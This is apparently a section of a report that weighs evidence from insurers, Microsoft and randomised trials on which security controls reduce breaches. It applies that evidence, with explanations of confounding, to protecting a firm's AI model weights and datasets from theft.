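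An organisation's attack surface, meaning everything that an outsider can reach and try to exploit, was the strongest predictor of incidents in the review. Much of it depends on the organisation's size. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains that each company managed accounted for 71 per cent of the differences in abuse of their networks. Dozens of security measures accounted for only another 3 per cent. The engineering firm can reduce its attack surface without shrinking its business by closing ports, switching off old protocols and removing login pages that nobody needs.

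The speed of installing security updates came second. Coalition found that customers with a single unresolved critical flaw were 33 per cent more likely to file a claim. Customers running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times more likely, the highest ratio in the study, although Coalition's own announcement (2023) put it at three times. No updates exist for such software, so a company can only replace it or cut it off from the network. A company that still runs it has probably neglected other security measures too, which would also raise the ratio.

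The evidence on monitoring comes only from questionnaires, because outsiders can't tell whether a company reads its logs. Monitoring individual machines and keeping central logs both ranked well, but Woods and Seymour found no basis for recommending one type of monitoring over another. The evidence on identity and access management comes from only two studies. It ranked second in one and twelfth in the other, IBM's study of breach costs.

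Woods and Seymour warn against concluding much from such thin evidence, because researchers have mostly studied what they could measure easily. An internet scan can detect an open port, but not a rule that two people must approve each copy of a weight file.

Two insurers compared email run on a company's own servers with email in the cloud. Coalition found that companies with more than $100 million in revenue that ran Microsoft's Exchange mail software on-premises were 260 per cent more likely to make a claim. At-Bay reported a claims frequency of 0.19 per cent for companies running Exchange, 0.14 per cent for users of Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07 per cent for users of Google's. A mail server accepts connections from the internet and its owner has to keep it updated, so these figures are evidence about exposed servers and are of little use for judging the engineering firm's file servers,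 which outsiders cannot reach directly.

### What "times less likely" means

*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (Marsh McLennan, 2023) is the most detailed comparison of controls in the review. The insurance broker, now called Marsh, matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It also counted notices of incidents that caused no insured loss. For each yes-or-no question, Marsh divided the share of "no" companies that had an incident by the share of "yes" companies that did. A result of 2 means that companies with the control were half as likely to have an incident as those without it.

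An invented example with 1,000 companies shows how the calculation works and how it can mislead.

| | With the control | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run companies | 18 of 450 had an incident (4%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| Badly run companies | 24 of 150 (16%) | 56 of 350 (16%) |
| All companies | 42 of 600 (7%) | 58 of 400 (14.5%) |

Of the companies without the control, 14.5 per cent had an incident, compared with 7 per cent of those with it. Companies without the control were therefore about 2.1 times as likely to have one. The rate with the control was 52 per cent lower, or 7.5 fewer incidents per 100 companies. Rates of 1.45 and 0.7 per cent would give the same ratio, but a difference of less than one incident per 100 companies.

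In this example, the control does not change the incident rate among either well-run or badly run companies. The difference in the bottom row arises because well-run companies have fewer incidents and are also more likely to have the control, a problem called confounding. Marsh tested each control on its own, so its results cannot show whether a control is useless, like this one, or halves the risk.

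Confounding can also hide a real benefit. Woods and Seymour give the example of financial firms, which invest in the best controls and still suffer many incidents because criminals prefer to attack them.

### Marsh's ranking

The table gives the ten questions with the highest scores in Marsh's 2023 study, followed by the study's combined score for MFA. Marsh published the scores, the share of companies that had each control, and an overall incident rate of 9.6 per cent. The last two columns are calculated from those numbers, assuming they all describe the same companies.

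| Control | Times less likely | Companies that had it | Incident rate with it | Incident rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings (hardening) | 5.58 | 96% | 8% | 45% |
| Managing administrator rights on desktop computers (privileged access) | 2.92 | 35% | 4% | 12% |
| Advanced security software on individual machines | 2.23 | 82% | 8% | 18% |
| Security operations centre with basic alerts | 2.19 | 88% | 8% | 18% |
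| High-severity updates within seven days | 2.19 | 24% | 5% | 11% |
| Simulated phishing at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% | 9% | 16% |
| Network intrusion detection | 1.67 | 88% | 9% | 15% |
| Critical updates within seven days | 1.57 | 53% | 8% | 12% |
| Opening email attachments in isolation first | 1.56 | 75% | 8% | 13% |
| Security operations centre with 24-hour staff and other extras | 1.56 | 85% | 9% | 14% |
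| MFA for remote login, administrators and sensitive data | 1.44 | Not given | | |

The hardening score depends on the 4 per cent of companies that answered no. In a sample of 1,000, that would be 40 companies, about 18 of them with an incident. A company that lacks hardening when 96 per cent of its peers have it is probably unusual in many ways, so hardening by itself is unlikely to account for a factor of 5.58.

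A control's ratio is also a poor guide to how many incidents the control could still prevent. Even if every ratio in the table measured a true effect, extending hardening to the companies that lacked it would cut the overall incident rate by about 15 per cent. Extending the control on administrator rights to every company would cut it by more than half, because two-thirds of companies did not have that control.

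Privileged access management ranked second, with 2.92, but the question behind that score was about administrator rights on desktop computers. The result supports the general principle of least privilege and is relevant to the engineering firm's laptops. Marsh did not ask about rights over cloud storage or about just-in-time access.

Some scores are poor measures of a control's effect. A target of installing high-severity updates within a week scored 2.19, but the same target for critical updates, which fix worse flaws, scored only 1.57. Only 24 per cent of companies met the high-severity target, so meeting it is probably a sign of an unusually disciplined security team. An operations centre with round-the-clock staff also scored lower than a basic one. Companies with only a basic centre answered no to the question about round-the-clock staff, which made the "no" group safer and the ratio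 smaller.

#### The 2025 update

Two years later Marsh repeated the study with newer answers and claims. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) ranks hardening first, followed by endpoint detection (security software on individual machines), logging and monitoring, training, and incident response planning. Privileged access management is not in the top five. Musselwhite's *Cyber incident response planning a key control in reducing cyber risk* (2025) reports the same announcement but puts response planning fourth, so a difference of one rank deserves little weight.

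Marsh reports three smaller effects within these categories:

- Each additional 25 per cent of laptops and workstations with endpoint detection went with a 10 per cent lower likelihood of a breach. If the steps compound, going from no coverage to full coverage goes with a 34 per cent lower likelihood.
- Companies using phishing-resistant MFA had a 9 per cent lower likelihood of a breach than companies using other kinds.
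- Companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13 per cent less likely to have a material incident.

These effects are much smaller than the 2023 ratios partly because Marsh asked a different question. Most of its clients now have the basic controls, so the useful comparison is between good and mediocre versions of the same control. According to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), the share of companies with endpoint detection rose from 82 to 91 per cent between the two reports, and the share with a target for patching critical flaws rose from 53 to 89 per cent. Between 90 and 100 per cent have MFA. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that endpoint detection went with fewer breaches when companies let it block suspicious programs instead of only reporting them, and that the quality of staff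 training mattered more than its frequency.

Response rehearsals are the least likely of the three to have caused the difference, because they prepare staff for what happens after an intruder gets in. A quick response could still stop a small intrusion from becoming a material one, and Marsh suggests that exercises prompt companies to improve other controls. A well-run company is also more likely to hold exercises, as in the invented example.

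#### Insurers' figures from 2026

In claims data from the insurer Coalition, customers with a VPN login page exposed to the internet (a VPN is an encrypted connection into a private network) were three to four times more likely to have an incident than those without one, according to Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026). Customers with exposed remote desktop software were three to eight times more likely to have one. Coalition's overall claims frequency was 1.54 per cent a year, so even a company with several times the usual risk would probably have no claim in a given year.

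At-Bay found something similar in more than 100,000 policy years of data (one policy year is one customer insured for a year). Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* (2026) reports that intruders came in through remote access services in 87 per cent of At-Bay's 2025 ransomware claims, and none of those claims began with an email. These figures are shares of claims, so they partly reflect how many companies use remote access. Coalition's ratios are the better evidence because they compare companies with and without the exposure.

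A hybrid organisation often has this equipment because staff and outside contractors need to reach its on-premises systems from elsewhere. The engineering firm could put its remote login pages behind a service that checks each user and device before showing the page. Judging by the insurers' figures, this would be a better use of its first month than buying most of the products available to it.

Insurers could use reliable rankings to set prices. But Pain and Romanosky (2026) report in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* that insurers still struggle to tell their customers' levels of risk apart, partly because they see little of what happens inside a customer's network.

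### Why MFA came last

Microsoft's account data seem to contradict Marsh's low score for MFA. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) studied business accounts in Microsoft's cloud identity service that showed suspicious activity between April and September 2022. They estimated that attackers took over 0.0079 per cent of all accounts with MFA and 1.0071 per cent of those without it, a reduction of 99.22 per cent. That would be a score of about 127 on Marsh's scale.

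Microsoft's researchers could not examine every account by hand, so they estimated the number of compromises with a method from epidemiology. Specialists reviewed a subset of accounts and confirmed 1,525 compromises with MFA and 15,195 without. The researchers used a random sample of all accounts to estimate the share of compromises the specialists had caught, which was about 2.6 per cent with MFA and 0.2 per cent without. Dividing the confirmed counts by these shares gave estimated totals of roughly 59,000 compromises with MFA and 7.1 million without.

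That correction accounts for much of the result. The published rates imply about 750 million accounts with MFA and 700 million without, so the confirmed cases alone would give a reduction of about 90 per cent. The rest depends on an estimate, which Meyer and colleagues do not explain, that specialists caught compromises of MFA accounts 12 times as often. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells the service, and companies that switch on MFA may be more careful in other ways.

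A second test, which relies less on estimates, covered 7,861 accounts with MFA whose passwords had leaked and where attackers had tried to use them. MFA stopped 98.6 per cent of these attempts. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66 per cent of cases, and Microsoft's own app failed in just under 1 per cent. Without MFA, an attacker with the right password would normally get in, so this is good evidence that MFA protects the individual accounts that use it.

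Google studied consumer accounts and obtained lower figures than Microsoft. According to Woods and Seymour's summary, verification through the owner's device stopped 94 per cent of attacks that began with phishing and 76 per cent of targeted attacks. Google counted only accounts that attackers were known to have tried to enter, whereas Microsoft's main estimate covers all accounts, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

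#### A ranking of the ten best

MFA came last of eleven in Marsh's ranking, but the other ten were the highest-scoring questions from a much longer questionnaire. No question about MFA made that top ten, so Marsh examined MFA separately, combining three questions into one score of 1.44. That score may be higher than those of many questions Marsh left out. The top ten also has no question on unsupported software, which had the highest ratio in Coalition's study.

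#### Accounts and companies

MFA can prevent only the incidents that depend on a stolen password. In Verizon's latest data, 13 per cent of breaches began with credential abuse and 39 per cent involved it. A control that stopped every breach in the first group would make a company 1.15 times less likely to be breached, rising to 1.64 times if it stopped every breach in the second. Marsh's 1.44 lies between the two, so a control that is nearly perfect for a single account could still have a score this low for a whole company. This is only a rough check, because Verizon's breaches are more recent than Marsh's claims and many of the victims already used MFA.

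#### Gaps in the rollout

Companies that say they use MFA have often left some accounts without it. Suppose the engineering firm has 200 accounts and attackers compromise them at the rates Microsoft found. The chance that attackers take over at least one account during the five-month study period is 87 per cent if none has MFA and 1.6 per cent if all do. If ten accounts are left out, the chance is 11 per cent, about seven times as high as with full coverage.

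The true figure for partial coverage is probably worse, because this calculation assumes attackers try accounts at random. Storm-0501 failed to get past MFA on several administrators' accounts and kept looking until it found one with no second factor. NetDiligence's *Ransomware Advisory Board* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of forensics companies and law enforcement, warns that attackers routinely get around MFA when weaker methods such as text messages remain available as a backup.

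#### Stronger attackers and careful companies

Woods and Seymour suggest that Marsh's clients may also face more capable attackers than the average account in Microsoft's data, since Marsh works with large organisations that are worth a targeted attack. The drop from 94 to 76 per cent in Google's data shows how much the type of attacker can matter. Some employees targeted by Storm-2949 also had MFA but approved the group's prompts.

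Marsh's three questions about MFA scored differently when taken separately. Requiring MFA for remote login scored 1.25, but requiring it for administrators scored 0.85 and for sensitive data 0.84. Scores below 1 mean that companies with the control had more incidents than those without. MFA is very unlikely to be the cause. Companies with valuable data probably both attract more attacks and protect their administrators better, as with the financial firms that Woods and Seymour mention. Some companies may also have added MFA after an earlier attack.

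Good management should have the opposite effect and make MFA look better than it is. In a study of ransomware victims by the companies Arete and Cyentia, 69 per cent of organisations with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent of those without. MFA doesn't help restore encrypted files, so the organisations that had it were probably better prepared in general. Marsh tested one variable at a time, so both kinds of confounding affect the score, and without the underlying data nobody outside the company can tell which effect is larger.

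The difference between accounts and companies and the gaps in the rollout could be enough to explain most of the contradiction. Microsoft's figure better reflects how well MFA protects one engineer's account, while Marsh's better reflects how much a company's total risk falls when it says it has MFA.

### Trials of phishing training

A randomised trial avoids confounding by assigning the control at random, so that both groups have roughly equal proportions of well-run and badly run companies, or of careful and careless employees. None of the studies that Woods and Seymour reviewed avoided confounding this way. Randomising whole companies would be difficult, because few would agree to go without a control. Researchers can randomise employees within a company more easily, which is why the best trials concern training.

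Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a trial of more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Over eight months the organisation sent them ten simulated phishing messages. Employees in the control group who clicked the link saw an ordinary error page. Those in the other groups who clicked saw one of four kinds of training. These differed in whether they were interactive and whether they referred to the message the employee had just received.

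On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, and their odds of clicking were 9.5 per cent lower. The content of the message mattered far more. Fewer than 2 per cent of the control group clicked on a message about resetting an email password, while 31 per cent clicked on one about holiday policy. If the engineering firm sent all 200 employees a message that would normally fool 28 of them, this training would reduce the number to about 25, though an intruder may need to fool only one employee.

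Employees completed only 24 per cent of training sessions, and more than half of all sessions ended within ten seconds. Those who finished an interactive session were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later message, but finishing was their choice and not randomly assigned, so they may have been more careful people to begin with. The study also found no link between how recently employees had completed their annual security course and how often they clicked.

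Two earlier randomised trials of phishing training also found no benefit. In one, which ran for 15 months with 14,000 employees, trained employees clicked phishing links slightly more often than untrained ones. The other, which was smaller, found no significant difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that older laboratory studies gave better results because the volunteers actually read the training material.

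In Marsh's 2023 data, by contrast, companies that ran simulated phishing had a rate of incidents 43 per cent lower than those that did not. Phishing started 16 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's latest data. If training cut the number of successful phishing attacks by 9.5 per cent, it would prevent about 1.5 per cent of breaches, far less than 43 per cent. Companies may gain something from simulations that the trial did not measure, such as staff who report suspicious messages sooner. But most of the gap in Marsh's data probably comes from other differences between companies that run simulations and those that don't. This is a reason to be cautious about the other ratios in Marsh's table, since no trial exists to check them.

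*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) shows how much confounding can distort data even when researchers follow the same people over time. The study followed 19,341 university employees who received 17 simulated phishing campaigns between 2016 and 2020. It was not a trial, and every employee who clicked saw a training page. Those who had clicked on one message clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9.3 per cent for those who had not. Because of confounding, this difference does not establish that clicking, or the training that followed it, made people more careless.

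Some people are more likely to click than others. When Hydari and colleagues allowed for these stable differences and for each person's history, the effect of an earlier click shrank from 10.8 percentage points to between 1.4 and 7.1. Stable differences account for between a third and nearly nine-tenths of the original effect. Hydari and colleagues conclude that they explain most of it, which fits the 1.4-point estimate better than the 7.1-point one. If they are right, organisations should protect frequent clickers with technical controls, such as phishing-resistant MFA, since further training is unlikely to change them much.

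### What carries over to weights and datasets

The studies in Woods and Seymour's review measure insurance claims, ransomware, infected machines, compromised email accounts and the cost of breaches, but none measures the theft of model weights. Fraud is the largest part of claims data. Coalition (2026) reports that compromised business email and fraudulent transfers made up 58 per cent of the incidents it saw. IBM's 2026 report has a finding closer to the subject, that 92 per cent of organisations with an AI incident lacked proper access controls, but it surveyed only organisations that had been breached.

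The findings on attack surface and patching still apply well to thefts of weights by outsiders, who have to take the same steps as a ransomware gang. An outsider who wants the engineering firm's checkpoints has to get in first, and exposed login pages and unpatched software let in both kinds of intruder. The findings do not apply to people who already have access. LLaMA and Miqu probably leaked through authorised recipients, and the utility's administrators can read the firm's weights however quickly the firm installs its updates.

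Microsoft's 99 per cent figure for MFA applies to the 20 engineers who can read the weights. It does not apply to the training job, the backup software and the other machine identities, which cannot use MFA, or to leaked keys, which were the main target of the thieves who attacked AI platforms in the autumn of 2026.

The results for endpoint detection and monitoring apply less well to weight theft, which can happen much faster than a ransomware attack. A ransomware gang usually has to explore a network, take over more accounts and encrypt many machines, which gives the victim's staff several chances to interrupt it. An intruder who already has the right credentials can copy the firm's weight file in under two minutes. Monitoring would help catch such an intruder while they were still looking for credentials, or during the copying if an egress limit stretched it over days. Marsh also measured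 coverage on laptops and workstations, and a company could have full coverage there without any on its GPU servers.

Backups help against ransomware because they let a victim restore its files. They can't undo a theft, though, and each backup of the weights is another copy to protect. Resource locks, which slowed Storm-0501's deletions, can't undo a theft either.

The insurers' studies apply more directly to datasets than to weights. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) found that 70 per cent of ransomware claims in 2025 involved the theft of data as well as encryption. Ransomware gangs take whatever files seem likely to embarrass the victim or its clients, which would include the engineering firm's inspection reports. A control that keeps these gangs out should therefore protect the reports, but it would not stop employees from pasting them into an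 unapproved AI service, which seldom leads to a claim.

These studies mostly leave out the controls designed specifically for weights. They do not test egress limits, two-person approval, confidential computing or reducing the number of copies. Support for these measures comes from RAND's experts, laboratory tests and reasoning about how a theft would work. Woods and Seymour regard correlations backed by technical understanding as a reliable way forward, but for these measures only the technical understanding is available.

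If one in 1,000 owners of valuable weights had them stolen each year and a control halved that risk, a study would need about 47,000 companies with the control and 47,000 without it, each observed for a year, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. For ordinary insurance claims, at Coalition's rate of 1.54 per cent, about 3,000 companies in each group would be enough. At-Bay's data cover more than 100,000 policy years, but few of those customers have weights worth stealing, and a victim who never notices the theft files no claim.
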